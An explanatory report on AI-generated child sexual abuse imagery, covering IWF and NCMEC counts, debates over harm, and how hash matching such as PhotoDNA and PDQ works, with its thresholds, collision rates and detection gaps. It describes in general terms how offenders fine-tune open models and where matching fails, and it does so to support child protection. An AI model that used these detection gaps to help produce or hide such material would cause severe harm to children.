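# Why Hash Matching and Cross-Border Enforcement Struggle with AI-Generated Abuse Imagery

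## What AI-generated abuse imagery is and how much has been found

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows the sexual abuse of a child or presents a child in a sexual way. Professionals now prefer this term to "child pornography", which appears mainly in laws. Online services look for CSAM mainly by comparing files with lists of images that trained people have confirmed to be illegal. This works because abuse images circulate as copies, often for years. Generative artificial intelligence produces new images that are on no list, and some of them show no child who exists. The usual term, "AI-generated CSAM", covers both wholly new images and photographs altered with the same software. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), a review of the technology and its harms, dates the sharp growth in misuse to the arrival of freely downloadable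 image models in 2021 and 2022.

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce new images, text or sound. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's written description, until a matching picture emerges. Where the model runs matters a great deal for child protection. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, check the output and keep a log. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on a private computer, with no provider in between. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen images, which makes its output more like those images. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that stores such a change.

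Platforms find suspect images through automated matching against known ones, software that classifies new images, or user complaints. US companies must report suspected CSAM they know of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) takes reports from the public and may also search for the material itself. Its analysts assess each image against UK law, work to have illegal ones removed, and add web addresses and hashes (short strings that serve as a file's fingerprint) to lists that companies use for blocking. Police try to identify the child and the offender, and prosecutors decide on charges. An image can disappear from a website without anyone finding out who made it. In IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), Helen Rance of the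 UK's National Crime Agency says police work on all online child sexual abuse, whether or not it involves AI, leads to nearly 1,000 arrests and the safeguarding of more than 1,200 children each month.

### Four kinds of material

Matching software, investigators and courts all treat a generated image differently depending on who, if anyone, is in it.

Some of this imagery starts as an ordinary photograph of a real child, often taken from social media, which software alters so that the child appears naked or in a sexual act. Nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, require no technical skill, and their users are often children. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and 11 boys had helped make or share the images.

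New images in the likeness of a real child come from a model that someone has fine-tuned on pictures of that child, perhaps a child actor or a neighbour's daughter. The model generates scenes that never took place, rather than altering a single photograph.

Offenders use the same method to make new images of known abuse victims, whose real abuse was recorded and whose faces analysts recognise. IWF calls one such victim "Olivia". A person she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the recordings spread widely. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained add-on files on those recordings. Hash lists can include the old images of her, but they can't include a newly generated one until somebody finds and assesses it.

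Wholly synthetic images depict no identifiable real child, though the models that generate them may have been trained on photographs of real children. Only some legal systems punish such images as they punish photographs.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention a simpler division that some researchers use, between AI-generated material, which is fully synthetic, and AI-manipulated material, which is a real image that someone has edited. This division suits a technical discussion but is too coarse here, because it puts a fabricated image of Olivia in the same class as an image of a person who doesn't exist. Real cases can also fall between categories, since editing tools can replace part of a photograph or make an existing abuse image more severe.

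A viewer often cannot tell from the picture which kind it is. Kerry Smith, IWF's chief executive, writes in the foreword to *Harm without limits* that analysts can often identify some images as synthetic only because they know the victims, and so know that the scene never happened. An analyst looking at a realistic image of an unfamiliar child does not have that knowledge. The image may have been made from a real schoolgirl's photographs, may show a child who does not exist, or may be a photograph of abuse that is still going on.

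### What the IWF has counted

IWF publishes the most detailed public counts of this material, while NCMEC counts the reports it receives. IWF analysts assess pages that the public reports to them and pages they find by searching, and a single report can contain one image or hundreds. They record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. Images realistic enough to pass for photographs go into the main count because UK law treats them as photographs. Cartoons and other non-photographic images go on a separate list.

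On that basis, IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated items in 2025, made up of 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos. It had counted 13 such videos in 2024. The 2025 items came from 491 reports, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and a further 82 items were classed as non-photographic.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
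| Reports | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | 6,994* | 4,586 (later 4,512) | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos together | 7,007* | 8,029 | – |

*By subtraction from IWF's two-year total of 15,036. The 2026 figures cover still images only.

The total rose 14% from 2024 to 2025, but still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. IWF notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, and its analysts have the impression that people who used to make stills moved to video, though they do not record this. IWF also warns that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The widely quoted 26,385% increase in videos is almost useless as a growth rate because it starts from a base of 13. But the jump is probably too large for a change in search habits to explain on its own, and it fits the analysts' description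 of jerky, obviously artificial clips in early 2024 and convincing full-motion video a year or so later.

The number of reports rose by 154% while the number of items rose by 14%. The average report held about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections can change a year's total substantially. IWF's search of one dark web forum over one month in 2023 found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that not all were illegal. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, its original account of 2024, gives higher figures for that year, 245 reports and 7,644 images, apparently because it includes non-photographic material. Comparing that image count with the 8,029 for 2025 gives growth of 5% instead of 14%.

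In October 2026, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. It found 6,310 in the half-year, which *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares with 4,512 for all of 2025. But IWF's data page for 2025, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives 4,586 images, which matches its combined total of 8,029 images and videos. Nobody has published an explanation of the difference. The most likely cause is a later correction to the database, since IWF does revise its figures. Its January release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), gave 3,440 videos, while later publications give 3,443. The 74-image difference barely affects the trend, which is a rise of 38% from the higher figure or 40% from the lower. More importantly, 2025 was a low year for still images. The 6,310 found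 in the first half of 2026 are still fewer than the 6,994 found in 2024, although at the same pace the 2026 total would be about 12,600.

AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 images that IWF analysts recorded as child sexual abuse in 2025. IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe of three classes in UK sentencing practice, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Among still images, 23% of the AI images were in Category A, compared with 15% of the rest, but the AI images also had a larger share in the least severe class, sexual posing, at 64% compared with 50%. Girls appear in 97% of the AI images. These figures can't be used to count the children shown, because creators often generate large sets of images of the same child.

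The true amount is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much. Analysts cannot see files that stay on a private computer or move through encrypted channels. They also mark an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is, so they record a convincing fake without that evidence as a photograph. This error should become more common as models improve, so the recorded share of AI-generated images could stay flat while the true share rises.

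Children's own reports of fake images mostly concern altered photographs. Report Remove, a UK service run by IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, or blocked before anyone posts them. Since 2025, children have been able to say on the form that they believe an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) gives 397 such reports in all of 2025, of which analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 221, and 420 in the first half of 2026, of which they confirmed 268. The label reflects the child's belief and covers any digital editing, with or without AI. Survey figures are far larger. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), a study of 11 countries with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, puts the number of children who said that someone had turned their images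 into sexual deepfakes in the past year at 1.2 million or more. That must be an extrapolation from samples, and the countries differ from the area IWF covers. Even so, the gap between hundreds and more than a million suggests that most altered photographs never reach a hotline.

### The evidence on harm

The evidence of harm is fairly direct when the image shows a real child, although the best survivor data predate AI-generated imagery. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by IWF, nearly 70% of survivors of recorded abuse said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. New images of the same person can only prolong that fear, though according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether AI material causes a distinct pattern of trauma. Children with no history of abuse can also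 be humiliated among their peers and blackmailed. NCMEC and the child-safety organisation Thorn studied reports of financial sexual extortion and found that 11% of the cases with an identifiable tactic involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child.

The harm of wholly synthetic images is harder to establish. The philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018, before the current generators existed, that material made without any real child may not be inherently harmful, and might even prevent abuse by giving some people an outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues set out to rebut the modern version of this argument, partly by looking at how the models were trained. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used training set of five billion captioned images that its publishers have since cleaned, so some generators learned in part from real abuse. This is a serious objection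 to those models, but it does not apply to every synthetic image because, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain, a model that has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult sexual material may be able to combine the two.

Their other main reply is that viewing such material makes people more likely to abuse children, but the evidence for this is weaker than their tone suggests. It comes largely from anonymous surveys of people who use CSAM on the dark web. In a survey of 5,171 people by the Finnish group Protect Children, 44% said that viewing had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. A later study by Insoll and colleagues found that people who used CSAM more heavily or used more extreme material were more likely to seek contact. IWF reads these results as "a clear link". But the respondents chose to answer, the questions concerned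 CSAM in general, and people with the strongest sexual interest in children may both view more material and seek more contact. Some population studies suggest the opposite, including one from the Czech Republic that associated wider access to pornography with less sexual crime, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues rightly say that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. Nobody has shown that AI material specifically raises or lowers offending.

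The review is a synthesis, and for AI material itself it relies heavily on reports by charities and on journalism. An industry-backed research fund paid for it. Portnoff works for Thorn, which sells services to technology companies, and Buckley used to lead child safety at Google. The authors declare all of this. Their fallback argument is that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims the material is harmless, because that claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. They leave room for research into whether some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, could help some people avoid offending.

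Wholly synthetic images can harm real children regardless of how they affect offenders. Police look for the children in abuse images in order to protect them, and a realistic image can lead them to make the same search for a child who does not exist. This takes time away from finding real children, some of whom are still living with their abuser. Mistaking a real photograph for a fake is worse, because police may then not look for the child at all.

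## How hash matching recognises a known image

Software can recognise a copy of a picture that an analyst has already assessed, so nobody has to judge it from scratch. The software computes a hash of the incoming file and searches a hash list for the same string or a similar one.

### Cryptographic hashes find exact copies

A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. MD5, a common one, turns any file into 128 bits, written as 32 characters, and SHA-1 produces 160 bits. The MD5 hash of the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is `9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6`. With a full stop at the end, it is `e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0`. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) point out in *Do You See What I See?*, a guide to automated content analysis, that changing the shade of one pixel in a large photograph also changes its hash.

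Two different files practically never share an MD5 hash by accident, so a match makes it almost certain that the files are identical. Looking up an exact hash is also fast, even on a very long list. Forensic examiners rely on such hashes when they search a suspect's hard drive for known files. But websites recompress and resize uploaded photographs, and each new version gets an unrelated hash. A list of cryptographic hashes therefore misses copies that any viewer would recognise as the same picture.

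### Perceptual hashes find similar pictures

A perceptual hash gives similar strings to images that look alike. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains the idea with a deliberately simple version. The software converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker. Ofcom's example photograph becomes 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Shrinking the image or saving it at lower quality barely changes the brightness of any square, so the copy gets the same or nearly the same 25 digits.

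As the crude version shows, such a hash records the layout of light and dark across the whole frame and holds no information about what is in the picture. In Ofcom's example, two quite different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

The most widely used perceptual hash in child protection is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from its creators' papers, a Microsoft presentation and other people's attempts to recreate it:

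1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. Lay 36 squares over it, six across and six down. Each is 6 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 2.
3. In each square, measure how sharply the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Add up the increases and the decreases separately, once going across and once going down, which gives four sums. Each sum runs from 0 to 255, and anything larger counts as 255.
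4. Write the 36 × 4 = 144 sums in a fixed order. That list of numbers is the hash.

Accounts of these steps differ, and some older outlines mention a working picture of 400 by 400 pixels and squares that do not overlap. The length of the hash doesn't show which account is right, because a six-by-six grid gives 144 numbers either way. Steinebach's hashes of simple test shapes support part of the reconstruction. Their patterns recur every 24 numbers, as they should if each row holds six squares with four sums each. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers in Leuven, ran leaked PhotoDNA code without knowing its inner workings for their 2026 study, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They report a hash of 1,152 bits, which is 144 numbers of 8 bits each. The form of the output is therefore well established, but the 26-pixel picture and the overlap remain a reconstruction.

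To compare two PhotoDNA hashes, the software usually calculates the Euclidean distance between them. It subtracts the numbers pair by pair, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Identical hashes are 0 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 3,060. If each of the 144 numbers differed by 12.5, the distance would be 150.

PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as open-source code in 2019, measures structure differently. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that PDQ owes much to pHash, an older public method, but that the company's engineers built it from the ground up. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* describes the steps. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, keeps only the brightness, blurs it and reduces it again to 64 by 64. It then applies a discrete cosine transform,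 which expresses the small picture as a sum of wave patterns. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 broad waves, in a block of 16 by 16, because broad waves carry the large shapes while finer ones carry the detail. It finds the median of these strengths and writes 1 for each wave above it and 0 for the rest.

PDQ converts each image into a hash, a string of 256 bits. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, because a nearly blank image has too little structure for a reliable hash. Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less.

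### A worked example

The example here is a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a wall. The distances in the table below are typical of those McKeown and Buchanan (2022) measured for PDQ on a large collection of Flickr photographs in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. The 16-bit fragments are invented and only illustrate the comparison.

| Picture | First 16 of 256 bits | Bits that differ from the original | Match at 31? |
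|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1011 0010 1110 0001 | 0 | Yes |
| The same photograph, enlarged by half | 1011 0010 1010 0001 | 6 | Yes |
| A 96-pixel thumbnail of it | 1011 0110 1110 0001 | 18 | Yes |
| An unrelated photograph | 0010 1110 0111 0100 | 128 | No |

Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as matching at a distance of 31 or less, according to instructions quoted in the documentation of one PDQ library on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. Meta's technical paper, quoted by another library on pkg.go.dev, leaves the choice to whoever runs the system and reports good results with "30, 20, or less".

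A limit of 31 accepts exactly the same pairs as a limit of 30. PDQ splits its values at the median, so half the bits in a hash are ones and half are zeros, and two such strings always differ in an even number of places. McKeown and Buchanan's figures support this, since every shortest, longest and median PDQ distance they list works out to an even number of bits.

If hashes were random 256-bit strings, false matches at this threshold would almost never happen. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. About 9.6 × 10³⁹ of them lie within 31 bits of any given string, which is the number of ways to choose up to 31 positions out of 256. The probability that two random strings match is therefore about 8 × 10⁻³⁸. A company that compared a trillion uploads with a list of ten million hashes would expect about 10⁻¹⁸ accidental matches.

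### Why real pictures collide

PDQ hashes of real photographs behave like random strings on average but not at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation about 8, almost exactly as expected for random strings. Among 50 million pairs of random strings, the closest should be about 84 bits apart, but the closest pair of photographs was 10 bits apart, well inside Meta's threshold. That pair may be two versions of one photograph, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed exact duplicate files from the collection but not near-duplicates. Even so, it shows why an error rate can't be calculated from the length of the hash.

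Photographs share structure, and some kinds share more than others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested how this affects two hashes, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, using one collection of scenes without people and another of 202,599 celebrity portraits. NeuralHash is a 96-bit hash that Apple built to find known abuse images in its users' photo storage. Apple withdrew the plan after heavy criticism over privacy, though the software remains on its devices. Both hashes confused some of the portraits with each other, but neither confused any two different pictures in the collection without people.

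The reason shows in the individual bits of NeuralHash. In a good hash, each bit should be 1 about half the time. For the scenes without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 in between 35% and 65% of pictures. For the portraits, 30 bits fell outside that range, so the hashes of any two portraits had many bits in common even when the faces differed. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first exact collision after about 280 trillion pictures, but NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000 portraits. Apple reproduced all of the study's results.

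PhotoDNA did better, but still far worse than its 1,152-bit hash length suggests. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two portraits as matching if their distance was at or below a threshold, and tested thresholds of 150 and 175, the range Steinebach had recommended. Among the roughly 20 billion pairs that 202,599 pictures form, they found one false match at 150 and 32 false matches at 175, or about one per 600 million comparisons. An ideal hash of only 34 bits would collide as often as PhotoDNA did at 150, and one of 29 bits as often as it did at 175.

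These rates are hard to reconcile with the official ones. A 2023 European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for any future technology, so it was a design target before anyone presented it as a measurement. Steinebach is equally sceptical of NCMEC's claim of fewer than one false match in a trillion.

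Part of the contradiction may come from the use of different units. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel divide the number of wrongly matched pictures by the number of pictures, and by that measure PhotoDNA misses its target by many orders of magnitude. Counted per comparison, their rate at the stricter threshold is within about a factor of three of 1 in 50 billion. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassified images, which favours their measure. Their measure is also closer to what a platform needs to know, because a platform compares every upload with the whole list. With a list of a million hashes, one false match per 20 billion comparisons means that one portrait in 20,000 is wrongly flagged. At a threshold of 175, about one in 600 is.

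Whether that false match rate is tolerable depends on how rare listed images are. The documentation for Facebook's open-source matching software describes a trial set-up large enough to detect harmful items that occur once in a million. At that frequency, if every upload were a portrait like those in the test, one false match in 20,000 (50 in a million) would mean that moderators saw 50 innocent pictures for each listed one.

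Live systems almost certainly do better than that. People upload many things other than portraits, and frontal pictures of celebrities probably resemble one another more than the pictures on an abuse list resemble ordinary uploads. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel concede that their collection may not represent real abuse material, which they could not obtain for testing. They say their false positive rate is in line with Meta's own figure for 2024, which was 0.12% after appeals. The comparison is loose, because Meta's figure leaves out any mistake that nobody contested. Their finding that the error rate depends on the kind of picture still holds, so a single figure for the whole system means little.

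Some collisions have more ordinary causes. In *Getting to grips with grid images*, Wilson, who heads software development at IWF, describes a recurring problem there. People who advertise abuse videos often combine frames into a single preview grid. IWF lists hashes of these previews too, but because a grid is mostly regular lines, its perceptual hash sometimes matches harmless images of simple repeating patterns.

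### The threshold trade-off

The match threshold is the largest distance between two hashes that still counts as a match. Raising it catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. PhotoDNA is the best example of this trade-off because Steinebach measured how much its hash changes when a copy loses quality, and the Leuven study measured how close the hashes of unrelated portraits are. The first figures in the table come from 40,000 photographs that Steinebach resaved at reduced JPEG quality.

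| PhotoDNA threshold | Recompressed copies missed (Steinebach) | Near-duplicate portraits missed (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) | False pairs among 202,599 portraits (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1% | – | 0 |
| 150 | 1.7% | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 32 |
| 250 | 0.1% | – | – |

The two columns of missed pictures differ by a factor of more than ten. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present their result as contradicting the earlier work, but the tests measured different things. Steinebach degraded a file by a known amount and checked whether the hash still matched. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched the portrait collection for pairs that ought to match, including pictures with different colour filters or nearly the same pose. A picture taken in nearly the same pose is a separate photograph, so a hash arguably should not match it. A miss rate of 1% to 2% at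 a threshold of 150 is the better estimate for ordinary recompressed copies. The rate is higher if the test includes everything a human viewer would call "the same picture", but nobody has a firm number for it.

Steinebach concluded that a threshold of 150 to 175 was a good compromise, because he saw no false matches in that range in his own tests. He added that a service checking billions of images a day against a larger list might need a lower threshold. The portraits support this, since the closest false pair was only 144 apart.

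PDQ involves the same choice. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, the hashes of thumbnails differed from those of their originals by 18 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the distances follow a bell curve, a threshold of 31 misses about 4% of thumbnails, while a threshold of 20, which Meta's technical paper also mentions, misses more than a third. Almost all enlarged copies would match at either threshold. Some other everyday edits change the hash by far more than 31 bits, so matching also misses copies that nobody meant to disguise.

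Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, and neither hash has a mandatory threshold. Each company sets its own, and a looser threshold misses fewer copies but gives staff more innocent pictures to review. Amazon has chosen an over-inclusive threshold. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately defeat perceptual hashes, which is one reason companies keep details of their systems secret.

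### From discovery to a list

An image goes on a hash list only after a trained person has looked at it and judged it illegal. Images come from public reports, analysts' own searches, companies that report a user's file, and police who seize a computer. IWF's analysts apply UK law and other organisations apply their own, so an image that is lawful in one country and criminal in another may be on one list but not another.

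Once analysts have confirmed an image, software computes its hashes, often of several kinds, such as a cryptographic hash for finding exact copies and a perceptual hash for finding altered ones. The hashes go on the list, and the image itself stays with the hotline or police force that may lawfully hold it. The system's main attraction is that companies can search for abuse images without possessing any, and moderators can identify some known images from a match instead of viewing them.

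NCMEC and IWF each maintain a hash list and share it with companies under contract. Interpol runs the International Child Sexual Exploitation database, which investigators use to compare seized images and identify victims. Companies also exchange hashes with one another. Facebook's *Get Started with ThreatExchange* describes a service where firms post PDQ hashes, comment on each other's entries and mark those they have also found on their own platforms. The largest lists hold millions of hashes, but these totals overstate the number of pictures, because one picture can have several hashes and a list may also count videos.

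Matching usually happens when a user uploads a file. The company's server computes the hash, compares it with a local copy of one or more lists, and blocks the file or sends it to a moderator if the distance is within the threshold. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, explains that US law requires companies to report known material but not to look for it. Servers cannot check end-to-end encrypted messages this way because they cannot read them. The UK and the EU have considered scanning files on the user's device before encryption. Disputes over error rates matter most for this approach because it would check far more pictures.

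Video is harder to match than still images. PhotoDNA for Video, which Microsoft released in 2018, samples frames from a video and hashes each one. Meta's TMK+PDQF computes PDQ-like measurements for the frames and condenses them into one hash for the whole clip. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide to connecting Meta's matching software to a moderation tool, gives PDQ as the method for images but MD5 for video, and MD5 cannot recognise a video that has been altered or recompressed. The same guide calls a match with a verified list a "strong, reliable signal". That is fair for most pictures, but the portrait tests are a good reason to have a person check a perceptual match before anyone acts on it.

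Hash matching depends on accurate lists, which outsiders can hardly check. Almost nobody outside the hotlines and the police may lawfully possess the underlying images, so a company that receives a hash has to trust that someone assessed the picture correctly. A wrong entry spreads to every company that uses the list. Ofcom also notes that a list is tied to its hash function. Switching to a better function requires computing every hash again from the original files, and entries whose originals were not kept are lost. The hashes are also not entirely anonymous. Researchers have recovered rough likenesses from perceptual hashes, although Steinebach asks how much of the likeness comes from the hash and how much from the recovery software's training pictures. Because the lists concern abuse victims, even a small leak of information is a reason to restrict access.

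### Removal services for people in the pictures

The same technique lets people act on images of themselves. StopNCII, which the UK charity SWGfL runs, is for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatens to share. NCMEC's Take It Down is for people whose images date from before they turned 18. In both cases, the person selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only that. Participating companies then look for matches on their services. Having to send the picture itself to a stranger would put many victims off.

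This privacy means nobody has confirmed what the hash stands for. Somebody could submit a holiday snapshot or a news photograph, so a company has to look at a match before removing anything. With Report Remove, the service that IWF runs with Childline, an IWF analyst assesses the child's picture, and the hash goes on IWF's list only if the picture is illegal. A company can therefore trust an entry from Report Remove more, but the child must let an analyst see the image.

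All three services can work before a picture has spread, which ordinary lists rarely can. A teenager threatened with exposure can submit the hash that evening, and participating companies can stop the first upload. The protection covers only those companies, and only that picture and close copies of it. A second photograph needs its own hash, even if it was taken on the same occasion.

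## Which generated images hash lists catch and which they miss

Hash matching misses a newly generated image because its hash isn't on a list yet. Once an analyst has assessed the image and listed its hash, matching can catch copies of it, just as it does for photographs. How much matching can stop depends on how often people reshare the same generated image, how soon analysts reach it, and whether anyone checks for it on the services where it appears.

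### What matching still catches

IWF puts realistic generated images on the same hash list as photographs, so a company that already uses the list starts blocking them without changing its software or deciding whether a picture is synthetic. IWF adds few items in a year compared with the millions of hashes already listed, but one hash can stop any number of later copies. IWF lists cartoons and other non-photographic images separately, so a company that uses only the first list won't recognise them.

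Hash matching can also catch old abuse images that users upload for a hosted model to alter. The output would be new, but the upload may have been on hash lists for years. If it matches, the provider can refuse the request and report the user before the model produces anything. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 145,000 reports of users who used generative AI to engage with or alter an abuse file. Another 30,000 or more concerned users who tried to generate abuse imagery by uploading a file with a written prompt. Only about 7,000 reports concerned people generating or possessing the finished material.

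NCMEC does not publish how companies detected these files. Some of the 30,000 uploads were probably ordinary photographs of children, which hash lists do not contain. Still, hash matching is the obvious way to spot a known abuse file among uploads, and the large number of reports about altered files suggests that it accounts for many of these detections. Companies mostly find what their software can detect, so the figures also reflect the tools they use.

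Developers can also check the pictures they collect for training against hash lists. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports of abuse images that companies had found in training data, in addition to the 1.1 million reports Amazon sent after scanning its own. Removing these images stops a model from learning directly from recorded abuse and takes copies out of circulation. However, the check misses any abuse image that nobody has listed, and it does nothing about models trained only on lawful pictures.

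### What matching misses

Hash lists catch only images that someone has already assessed, or near copies of them. They have always missed new photographs of abuse too, but each photograph requires access to a child, while a generator can produce another image in seconds. When someone generates a large set of images of the same child, each image needs its own hash unless it is nearly identical to one already on the list. A looser match threshold would catch only a few of the closest variants and would produce more false matches.

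Some of the trade no longer involves sharing images. In 2025, IWF found subscription sites that gave customers access to models of particular children, some of them clearly based on known abuse victims, so that customers could generate whatever they chose. Each customer may end up with images that no one else has, so a list of image hashes is of very little use against these sites.

Fakes of schoolchildren are hard to catch because one may pass between a few classmates and harm the child within a day, without reaching a hotline or a second platform. The child pictured is often the first person outside the group to know about the image. NCMEC accepts generated images in Take It Down, so a child who has a copy of the fake can submit its hash before it spreads further.

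### How much of the material matching can catch

A simple formula shows how these limits combine:

**share caught = repeat share × listing share × match rate**

The repeat share is the proportion of abusive uploads that copy a previously uploaded picture. The listing share is the proportion of those repeats that were already on the company's hash list when uploaded. The match rate is the proportion of listed repeats that the software recognises. Each later proportion is measured within the group defined by the previous one, so their product is exact even if the three are not independent. The formula ignores the rare case in which someone lists a picture before anybody uploads it, as a child can do with Take It Down.

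The figures in this table are hypothetical. They illustrate how the formula works and are not estimates.

| Of 1,000 abusive uploads | Long-circulating material | Generated material |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of an earlier upload | 900 (0.9) | 400 (0.4) |
| Repeats already on the list | 810 (0.9) | 200 (0.5) |
| Listed repeats that the software matches | about 770 (0.95) | 190 (0.95) |
| Share caught | 77% | 19% |

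The figure of 0.9 for repeats of older material has some support. Facebook said in 2021 that more than 90% of the child exploitation content it reported to NCMEC in October and November 2020 was the same as, or visually similar to, content already reported, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. This probably overstates the repeat share, because a company that relies on matching will mostly report what matches. The match rate of 0.95 is roughly what earlier tests found for ordinary resized and recompressed copies. The 0.4 and 0.5 are guesses, because neither IWF nor NCMEC publishes how often listed generated images turn up again.

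If pictures are uploaded an average of *n* times each, the share of uploads that are repeats is 1 − 1/*n*, because only the first upload of each picture is new. At ten uploads per picture, the repeat share is 0.9. A repeat share of 0.4 means five uploads for every three pictures, so at least a third of the pictures appear only once.

Matching also stops a smaller share of repeat uploads when pictures are rarely repeated. Suppose analysts list a picture after its second upload. If people upload it ten times in all, matching can stop eight of the nine repeats. If they upload it only twice, matching stops none, and listing it helps only if a copy surfaces later. Analysts on a fixed budget would therefore do best to list the generated pictures that are already spreading, but they can identify these only if companies tell them which pictures moderators keep seeing.

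The listing share rises when pictures are listed faster and when more companies use the lists, since a hash helps only the companies that hold it. More analysts could list pictures sooner, and companies that exchange hashes directly can protect one another on the day a moderator confirms a picture. By the formula, raising the listing share for generated material from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the share caught from 19% to 34%, but someone would still have to look at every picture.

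Better hash functions and looser thresholds raise the match rate, but even a perfect match rate would increase the share of generated uploads caught only from 19% to 20%. Adding instant listing would bring it to 40%, because the other 60% are images appearing for the first time. Improving a hash list can't raise the share of uploads that are repeats, which depends on how people use generators and will probably fall as generators get easier to use. Stopping new images takes software that can recognize abuse imagery it hasn't seen before, or safeguards that prevent people from generating it.

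Hash matching can expose a high share of the people uploading generated images even if it catches a low share of the uploads. If someone uploaded 20 generated pictures and each had an independent 19% chance of a match, the chance of at least one match would be about 98.5%. In practice the chances are not independent. A collector who passes on popular images could well be matched several times, while a person who shares only new output has almost no chance of a match. Matching is therefore much better at finding collectors than creators, although it can still catch a creator who also keeps older abuse images.

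### Where nobody checks

This applies only to services that scan. Covering all sharing means multiplying the result by the proportion of uploads that go through those services. If that were half, the hypothetical 77% would fall to about 38% and the 19% to under 10%.

If someone runs an open-weight model at home and never uploads the output, police find the files only if they seize the computer for some other reason. An examiner then has to look at every file that isn't on a hash list.

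End-to-end encryption creates a different gap, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message and the company's server has no readable picture to hash. IWF argues for a check at the point of upload. The app would hash the picture on the sender's phone before encryption, compare the hash with a list of confirmed abuse images, and refuse to send a match. IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* presents a paper arguing that services can block abuse images this way and keep end-to-end encryption. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, IWF describes matching against known images as effective, already in use and respectful of privacy.

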